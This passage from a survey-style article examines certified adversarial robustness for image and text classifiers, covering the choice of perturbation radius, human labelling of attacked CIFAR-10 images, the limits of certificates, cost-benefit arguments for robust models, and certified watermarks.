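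The comparison with the undefended classifier needs care because the first column is based on only about 21 digits. In the 2019 paper, a different undefended classifier agreed with people on none of the ℓ∞ digits and on 54% of the ℓ0 digits, no better than some robust ones. Tramèr and colleagues got better evidence from a series of classifiers they trained themselves at radii from 0 to 0.4. As the training radius grew, agreement with people on the altered digits fell. A classifier trained at 0.2 already did worse than an undefended one on changes of 0.3 or more.

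They also tested a published classifier proven to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered by up to 0.4, the classifier's label matched the original 96% of the time but matched the label people gave only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-altered digits, it matched people's label 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

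The proof is correct, but as with the handwritten 3 and 8 earlier, it guarantees that the classifier mislabels any image of a different digit inside a certified ball. The 87% certified accuracy includes these guaranteed errors as part of its successes. A better certifier would not help, because raising certified accuracy at 0.4 would guarantee more of these errors.

### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

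A classifier can ignore changes this large and still label about 99% of ordinary digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues explain how with a made-up task in which a few clues to the label are too robust. The true label z is +1 or −1. The first number in the input is z/2, and it alone determines what a person would see. The second number is normally only weakly related to the label, but in the cleaned-up data used for training and testing, it equals z 99% of the time.

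A classifier that uses only the second number is right on 99% of this collection. An attacker who may change each number by up to 0.99 cannot flip the second number's sign, so robust accuracy at that radius is also 99%. But changing the first number by slightly more than 0.5 flips the true label without changing the classifier's output, so its worst-case agreement with people at radius 0.99 is zero.

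In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be a shortcut of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues note that it helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, though it is presumably a poor guide to whether handwriting in general shows an 8. The MNIST digits were centred and straightened before publication, and both the training and test sets lack the awkward cases that would expose the shortcut.

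If the shortcut depends on a lack of variety in the data, adding variety should help. Classifiers trained on digits that an attacker had rotated and shifted slightly, then altered within the ball, agreed with people more often than those trained without the rotations. At large radii, they still did worse than an undefended classifier.

No choice of radius removes the conflict entirely. Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image with a different true label, which is r_in when "similar" means "same label". A classifier certified only up to ε*(x) may misclassify images farther away that have the same label as x, and one certified beyond ε*(x) must misclassify the nearest image with a different label.

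This choice would be unnecessary if the distance placed every image with the same label as x closer to x than any image with another label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance like this is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With such a distance, anyone could store one example of each class and label every new image correctly by its closest example. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could set the distance to 0 for two images with the same label and 1 otherwise. Defining robustness this way would therefore require a perfect classifier.

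The theorem places a strong requirement on the distance, since a blurry 3 and a neat 3 in another handwriting must both be closer to x than any other digit is. A weaker requirement is enough to cover only slight alterations of x, and the perceptual and learned sets described earlier are attempts to do this.

The same problem arises with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph, which took an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of that size is imperceptible, but a classifier robust to every change that large would fail to recognise the pineapple. This can happen with any photograph of a small object, because covering the object changes few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues expect the trade-off to become visible on such photographs once researchers can train networks that are robust at large radii. Some defences for CIFAR-10 already aim at 32/255,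 four times the customary radius, and other researchers have shown that changes of this size can turn an image of one class into another.

### How well people do at 8/255

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the customary CIFAR-10 radius has the same problem. They came to the question by studying why accuracy under attack had stalled at around 70%. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures of varying quality, and fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. With the best possible pictures, one of these is

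L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, and E is the loss that remains. When the team converted this remaining loss to accuracy, the limit was about 90%.

A limit below 100% could mean that the formula or the training method is flawed, or that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To find out, three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the 2,629 test images that the record network misclassified under AutoAttack.

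The three people gave the original label for about 64% of these images on average. If they also labelled the 7,371 images on which the attack failed correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit predicted by the formula. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the 2,629 images correctly, which gives 85.31% under the same assumption.

The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. About 39% of these were "deceptive": the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, as when an attacked image of a horse looked like some other animal. The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

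For roughly 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, the ball of radius 8/255 appears to contain an image that people can't reliably match to its original label. About 280 of these images, or nearly 3% of the test set, are deceptive. They are more serious than the ambiguous ones because a classifier that kept the original label would give a different answer from people, whereas no label is clearly right for an ambiguous image.

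The 90% figure is less certain than the existence of these images, because it rests on the answers of only three people, all of whom worked on the project. They also did about 25% better on the unaltered versions of the same images, which implies that they would have missed some 300 to 400 of the 2,629 without any attack. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some are hard to recognise even unaltered. Up to four of the nearly ten percentage points between 90.46% and 100% may therefore be unrelated to the radius. The team put some of the images into a public online quiz so that others could add their answers.

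There is also reason to think that more than 727 balls are flawed. The attack searched only for images that fooled the network, so nobody examined a ball if the network kept its label throughout the search. Such a ball could still be flawed, because the MNIST experiments showed that a robust classifier can keep its label on an image that people read differently. The benchmark then records a success.

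Human accuracy may also fall if an attacker tries to fool people, as in the third groups of the studies by Sharif and colleagues. Bartoldson and colleagues say that their figures don't describe how well people would do under such an attack. The 90% is therefore an estimate for one set of images made to attack one network, and attacking a different network would produce different images.

### Smaller radii and separate radii

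Bartoldson and colleagues propose keeping the radius and removing the 727 images from the benchmark. This raises the record network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. Removing the images makes it easier to compare a network with people, but the benchmark then no longer tests smaller changes to those images that leave the label clear.

Using a smaller radius would keep every picture in the test, and certificates benefit from it a good deal. These are the results that Melis and colleagues report for their method at two radii on each collection:

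| Data | Radius | No attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy is more than 25 points lower at the larger radius. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that a larger radius hurts certified training more than it hurts training on attacked images. They attribute this to hidden units that output zero for negative inputs. If such a unit's input can be positive at some points in the ball and negative at others, the certifier has to allow for both, which makes its over-estimate looser. A larger ball leaves more units in this state. Moving the classes closer together had the same effect in experiments on artificial data.

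This does not show that 2/255 is the right radius. That radius excludes more of the harmless changes that an attacker could use, and the improved scores are for an easier task. The human ceiling also does not explain the low certified scores, since 35.84% and 40.39% are far below 90%.

Jacobsen and colleagues doubt that any single radius suits a whole collection of images, because some pairs of classes were much easier to turn into each other than others. Their program always turned a 1 into a 7 or a 4, which gave more convincing digits than other targets did. A common radius small enough for the easiest pairs is unnecessarily small for the rest. Setting a separate radius for each image would avoid this, but would require choosing many thresholds, the difficulty described earlier.

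## What a certificate for an imperfect set is worth

Most published certificates cover a ball that leaves out many of the changes an attacker could make. Their defenders argue that robustness within the ball is still necessary. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness within an ℓp ball does not imply robustness against realistic attackers, but they think a model that isn't robust within the ball is "almost certainly" not robust against those attackers either. Bansal and colleagues apply the same argument to watermarks, and call preserving the watermark against changes within the ball a prerequisite for defending the perfect threat model, P. Mangal and colleagues call ℓp robustness a "minimal requirement" for using models safely where security is critical.

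### When a failure inside the ball is no fault

The argument works if the ball lies inside P, because every failure in the ball is then a failure on P. Carlini and colleagues state this premise only as the assumption that small changes keep the true label, and it doesn't hold at every radius in use. If someone redraws an MNIST digit as a different digit within a radius of 0.4, a classifier that gives the new label fails the robustness test, even though people agree with its answer. A watermark also fails the test if it disappears from a model inside the ball of radius 1.8 that has 8.4% accuracy, even though the owner has lost nothing of value.

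The attacker must also be able to reach the damaging point. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that the ball is too generous to attackers as well as too restrictive. It is too generous because moving anywhere in it takes complete control over the input. Someone who wears printed glasses to fool a camera controls the scene but not each pixel. If the only damaging changes in the ball require exact pixel values, the camera system fails on the ball but may still be safe from this person. The "almost" in the claim by Carlini and colleagues leaves room for such cases.

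Even when both premises hold, the argument shows only what a finished defence must include, not that work on robustness within the ball helps achieve robustness to the rest of P. Mangal and colleagues cite two studies in which ℓp robustness improved robustness to other changes. But the ℓ∞-trained classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues tested almost always failed at least one of their unfamiliar attacks.

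Carlini and colleagues also give a reason to study worst cases even when there is no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. A deliberate search for failures may find it much sooner.

### Ending the race between attacks and defences

A certificate can prove that no attack inside the ball will succeed, which testing with attacks alone cannot do. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual cycle of defences and attacks. Training on one-step attacks led to multi-step attacks, which researchers countered with defensive distillation, which others then broke. Watermarks have followed a similar pattern, in which they are claimed to resist removal and are then removed.

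Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a proof could end this arms race. For a network with one hidden layer, they proved that no attack changing each MNIST pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the test error above 35%. Melis and colleagues have since certified 98.53% of test digits at the same radius, which limits the error to 1.47%. No new attack within that radius can overturn either result, but a better attack can lower an accuracy measured only by attacking the model.

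Mangal and colleagues add that the methods also apply to sets that are not balls of pixels. The rotations of a picture do not form an ℓp ball, but a certifier can bound the angle, which is a single number. For text, the set might contain every sentence made by inserting a few tokens (words or pieces of words). *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) applied such a certificate to a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics, and certified 89.3% of predictions against one inserted token, 61.8% against three and 14.6% against five. Choosing the set is no easier here, because one inserted "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, though it rarely changes the topic.

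### What certified accuracy guarantees

A certificate concerns one input at a time. Mangal and colleagues prove what a whole collection of them implies. Their theorem has two conditions:

- Natural inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart.
- The true label stays the same everywhere within ε of each natural input.

The model's accuracy against any attacker limited to changes of size ε is then at least its certified accuracy. By the second condition, the altered input x + δ has the same true label as x. If the model labels x correctly and has a certificate there, it gives x + δ the same label, which is also correct, whatever δ the attacker picks.

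The proof uses only the second condition, which implies the first for images. If two differently labelled images were less than 2ε apart, the image halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need both labels. The first condition does not imply the second. MNIST at a radius of 0.3 meets the first, but people still changed their label for 26% of the digits that a researcher had altered by hand within that radius. Mangal and colleagues support the first condition with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between classes, and treat the second as a basic motive for wanting robustness.

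Suppose a model has certificates for 94% of digits, as the one by Melis and colleagues does at a radius of 0.3, and the balls around 26% of digits contain a different digit. Then at least 20% of digits are in both groups, since 94 + 26 − 100 = 20. For these, an attacker can change the true label while the certificate guarantees that the model keeps the old one. Accuracy against such an attacker is therefore at most 80%, so the certified 94% is not a lower limit on it. The 80% is rough because the 26% comes from only about 50 digits.

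The theorem also refers to all the inputs the data source could produce, while researchers measure certified accuracy on a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits this difference. With 10,000 test images, the true accuracy is at most about 1.5 percentage points below the measured one, at 99% confidence. That margin applies to one trained network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that retraining with a different random seed changes certified robustness by more than most published improvements. Seeds that did better than average on one test set did not always do so on a second.

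### Certificates for attacked pictures

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. Their main argument is that a certificate does not show whether a picture is clean or attacked, a problem they call "detection without distinction". A certifier measures how far a picture is from the nearest one that the model labels differently, and it can do this for any picture, including one that an attacker has already altered.

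Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class a probability of 0.75. With two classes, the smoothing formula gives every picture a certified radius of about 0.67σ, where σ is the noise level, whether or not the label is right. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) shows that attackers can exploit this in practice by making large but visually subtle changes that give a picture both a wrong label and a large certified radius.

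Mangal and colleagues have a second theorem that seems to contradict this. They prove that if a model answers only when it can certify radius ε, any input it answers "is not an adversarial example". They reason that the original picture lies within ε of the received one, so the certificate around the received picture also covers the original, and both get the same label.

The two results agree once we state how far the attacker can move a picture. Suppose the operator requires a radius of 0.5. An attacker who can move a picture by at most 0.5 cannot change the answer and still pass the check. One who moves it by 3 may land well inside the region of another label and receive a certificate there. The operator sees only the picture that arrives and cannot measure how far the attacker moved it. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds for a bounded attacker, so their objection is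 about which attackers it covers. They also point out that an unchanged answer may have been wrong from the start.

Changing the norm is another way out of the ball. For a picture with d numbers, Cullen and colleagues show that an ℓp certificate of radius r covers an ℓq ball of radius

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r.

For a CIFAR-10 image, where d is 3,072, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.009, or 2.3/255, well below the usual 8/255.

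Publishing certificates may help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and Montague, 2023) used them to build smaller adversarial changes than earlier attacks had found. An attacker who sees a radius of 0.5 knows that searching any closer is pointless. The paper therefore recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This may slow down an outsider, but anyone with the model can compute its certificates. The attack does not break the guarantee, because the changes it finds lie outside the certified radius.

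### What users would need to know

Cullen and colleagues say that someone choosing a certification method has little information to guide the choice. Papers seldom compare memory use, running time and how easily the work can be split across machines. Randomized smoothing runs the model many times, but it needs only enough memory for the model, and the runs can happen in parallel. Interval methods typically need a single pass, but their memory use limits the size of the network. An annual verification competition compares running times and success rates under controlled conditions, but only for interval-type methods.

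Users also lack a way to interpret the radius. An ℓp radius of 2 might reach every other picture in a collection or none, and users can't tell which from the number alone. Cullen and colleagues suggest mapping where real inputs lie, using a technique called instance space analysis. This would help rule out radii that are plainly too large, but, like the distances between classes, it would account only for pictures that someone has collected.

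Their other proposals include certificates for several norms at once, tests on more varied data, and a shared, audited code base modelled on OpenDP, an open project for privacy software. They also want organisations to treat a certificate as one input to risk management, alongside rules, screening and human checks.

Without such changes, they fear "security theatre", in which the word "guarantee" leads people to neglect other protections. To the objection that a partial improvement is still an improvement, they answer that the harm from complacency could outweigh the benefit. They support this mostly by analogy with privacy guarantees, where researchers have studied users' expectations. Mangal and colleagues observe that few practitioners have adopted certified defences, so there may not yet be many users to study.

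### Attacks that do not justify the cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, question whether most companies should pay for robustness in the first place. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one of accuracy A − z, when a share p of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model and none beats the robust one. If all errors cost the same, the robust model breaks even when

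z = A · p.

If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. Certified training on CIFAR-10 typically halves accuracy, as described earlier. By this rule, it would be worthwhile only if at least half of all inputs were attacks, even before counting the cost of training.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If an error under attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the same comparison gives

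k · p · (A − z) = (1 − p) · z.

In the 95% example, the robust model is still worth using if it loses up to about 9 points of accuracy when k is 10, or up to about 48 points when k is 100. Raff and colleagues say that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts.

They also argue that attackers usually have easier options. A criminal able to alter a medical scan undetected could more easily alter the patient's record. In China, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face check and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have replaced the face check with fingerprints or a cryptographic key. After reviewing eight such cases, they found robust models most useful where attackers had already stolen data, or where a company ships the model to its users, as antivirus firms do. Eight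 public cases are a small sample, and they leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

Raff and colleagues partly agree with Mangal and colleagues. The latter's "minimal requirement" applies to security-critical uses, and Raff and colleagues also recommend robust models for high-risk systems at banks, governments and suppliers of widely used models. They expect the need to grow because, as companies fix their other weaknesses, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

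### Paying less for a weaker guarantee

The total computation needed for certification depends on how often someone has to do it. A watermark's owner needs 10,000 noisy copies to certify one model, and embedding the watermark roughly doubles the training time. An image service that wants a proof for every answer must repeat the certification for each picture. In tests by Zargarbashi and colleagues, randomized smoothing on ImageNet used 2,000 runs of the network per picture, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it.

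They replace the second step with a cheap substitute, the proxy certificate. Before deployment, the operator runs the full certifier on a few hundred clean pictures and notes which ones it cannot certify. The operator then sets a confidence threshold high enough that the proxy rarely approves noisy versions of those pictures. After that, the proxy needs one run per picture. It adds noise once and approves the label if the network's confidence is above the threshold. These are the results for an ℓ2 radius of 0.14:

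| | Full certificate | Proxy alone | Proxy, then full certificate if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per picture | 2,000 | 51 | 829 |
| Pictures approved | 70.06% | 56.11% | 72.35% |
| Guarantee | For each picture | On average | On average |

The full certificate limits the chance of error for each picture it approves. The proxy guarantees only that, on average, no more than 5% of all inputs are both approved and given a changed label. Since the proxy approved 56% of pictures, this limit allows up to 9% of its approvals to be wrong, although measured false approvals were 2.29% of all inputs.

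A low average error rate is weak protection against an attacker who can choose which pictures to target. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control which clean pictures arrive, and they warn that the error rate can exceed 5% for rare classes. An attacker who found a picture on which the proxy often fails could submit it repeatedly. They recommend the proxy for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

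The proxy also saves less at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5, it approved 29% of pictures, compared with 55% for the full certificate. The proxy uses whichever radius the operator chose for the full certificate, so it does not help decide whether 0.14 or 0.5 is the right one.

### Stating the claim in full

A reader can judge a certificate only if its publisher states the set, the reason for the radius, whether the set is claimed to contain P or lie within it, and the evidence for that claim. Stating the set also shows what would count as breaking the defence. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. An attack with small ℓ∞ changes may show that the defence is of limited use, but it does not refute the claim. For evidence about how the set relates to P, Jacobsen and colleagues recommend human studies wherever the true label of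 an altered picture is in doubt.

The early MNIST certificate by Raghunathan and colleagues gives the set and the limit on errors in one sentence. The sentence does not explain why the radius is 0.1 or whether every digit within it keeps its label. The watermark certificate by Bansal and colleagues can be stated more fully, because they discuss the choice of radius. This is the claim for their CIFAR-10 model with the text overlay, at radius 0.6:

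| What to state | The claim |
|---|---|
| Property | Median trigger-set accuracy over noisy copies of the model stays at 100%, at the confidence level used for the estimate. |
| Set | All changes to the weights of this ResNet-18 with an ℓ2 length below 0.6. |
| Reason for the radius | It is the largest radius tested at which an attack left test accuracy above 80%. |
| Inclusion claimed | The ball is sufficient: every model in it still works. It is not necessary, because ordinary fine-tuning produces working models outside it. |
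| Evidence | One attack of 40 steps failed to push accuracy below 80%. A stronger attack could refute the inclusion, and nobody has proved it. |
| Conditions of use | The verifier needs the suspect model's weights and must add noise to them. |
| Cost | Test accuracy falls from 89.3% to 86.0%, and training takes about twice as long. |

The paper's abstract shortens this claim, describing the watermark as "guaranteed to be unremovable" unless the weights move beyond a threshold. That is true of the smoothed watermark, but a reader could easily miss that a thief can cross the threshold in a fraction of an epoch of training, or that the guarantee does not apply if the owner checks for the watermark only by sending the model pictures.

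The conditions of use also limit what the certificate adds. An owner who has the suspect model's weights can recognise a copy within 0.6 by comparing them with the original's, even without a watermark. The comparison does not show who trained the model first, but a trigger set the owner registered in advance could help establish that. For copies farther away, the weights alone may be less conclusive, and the owner has to rely on the removal experiments.
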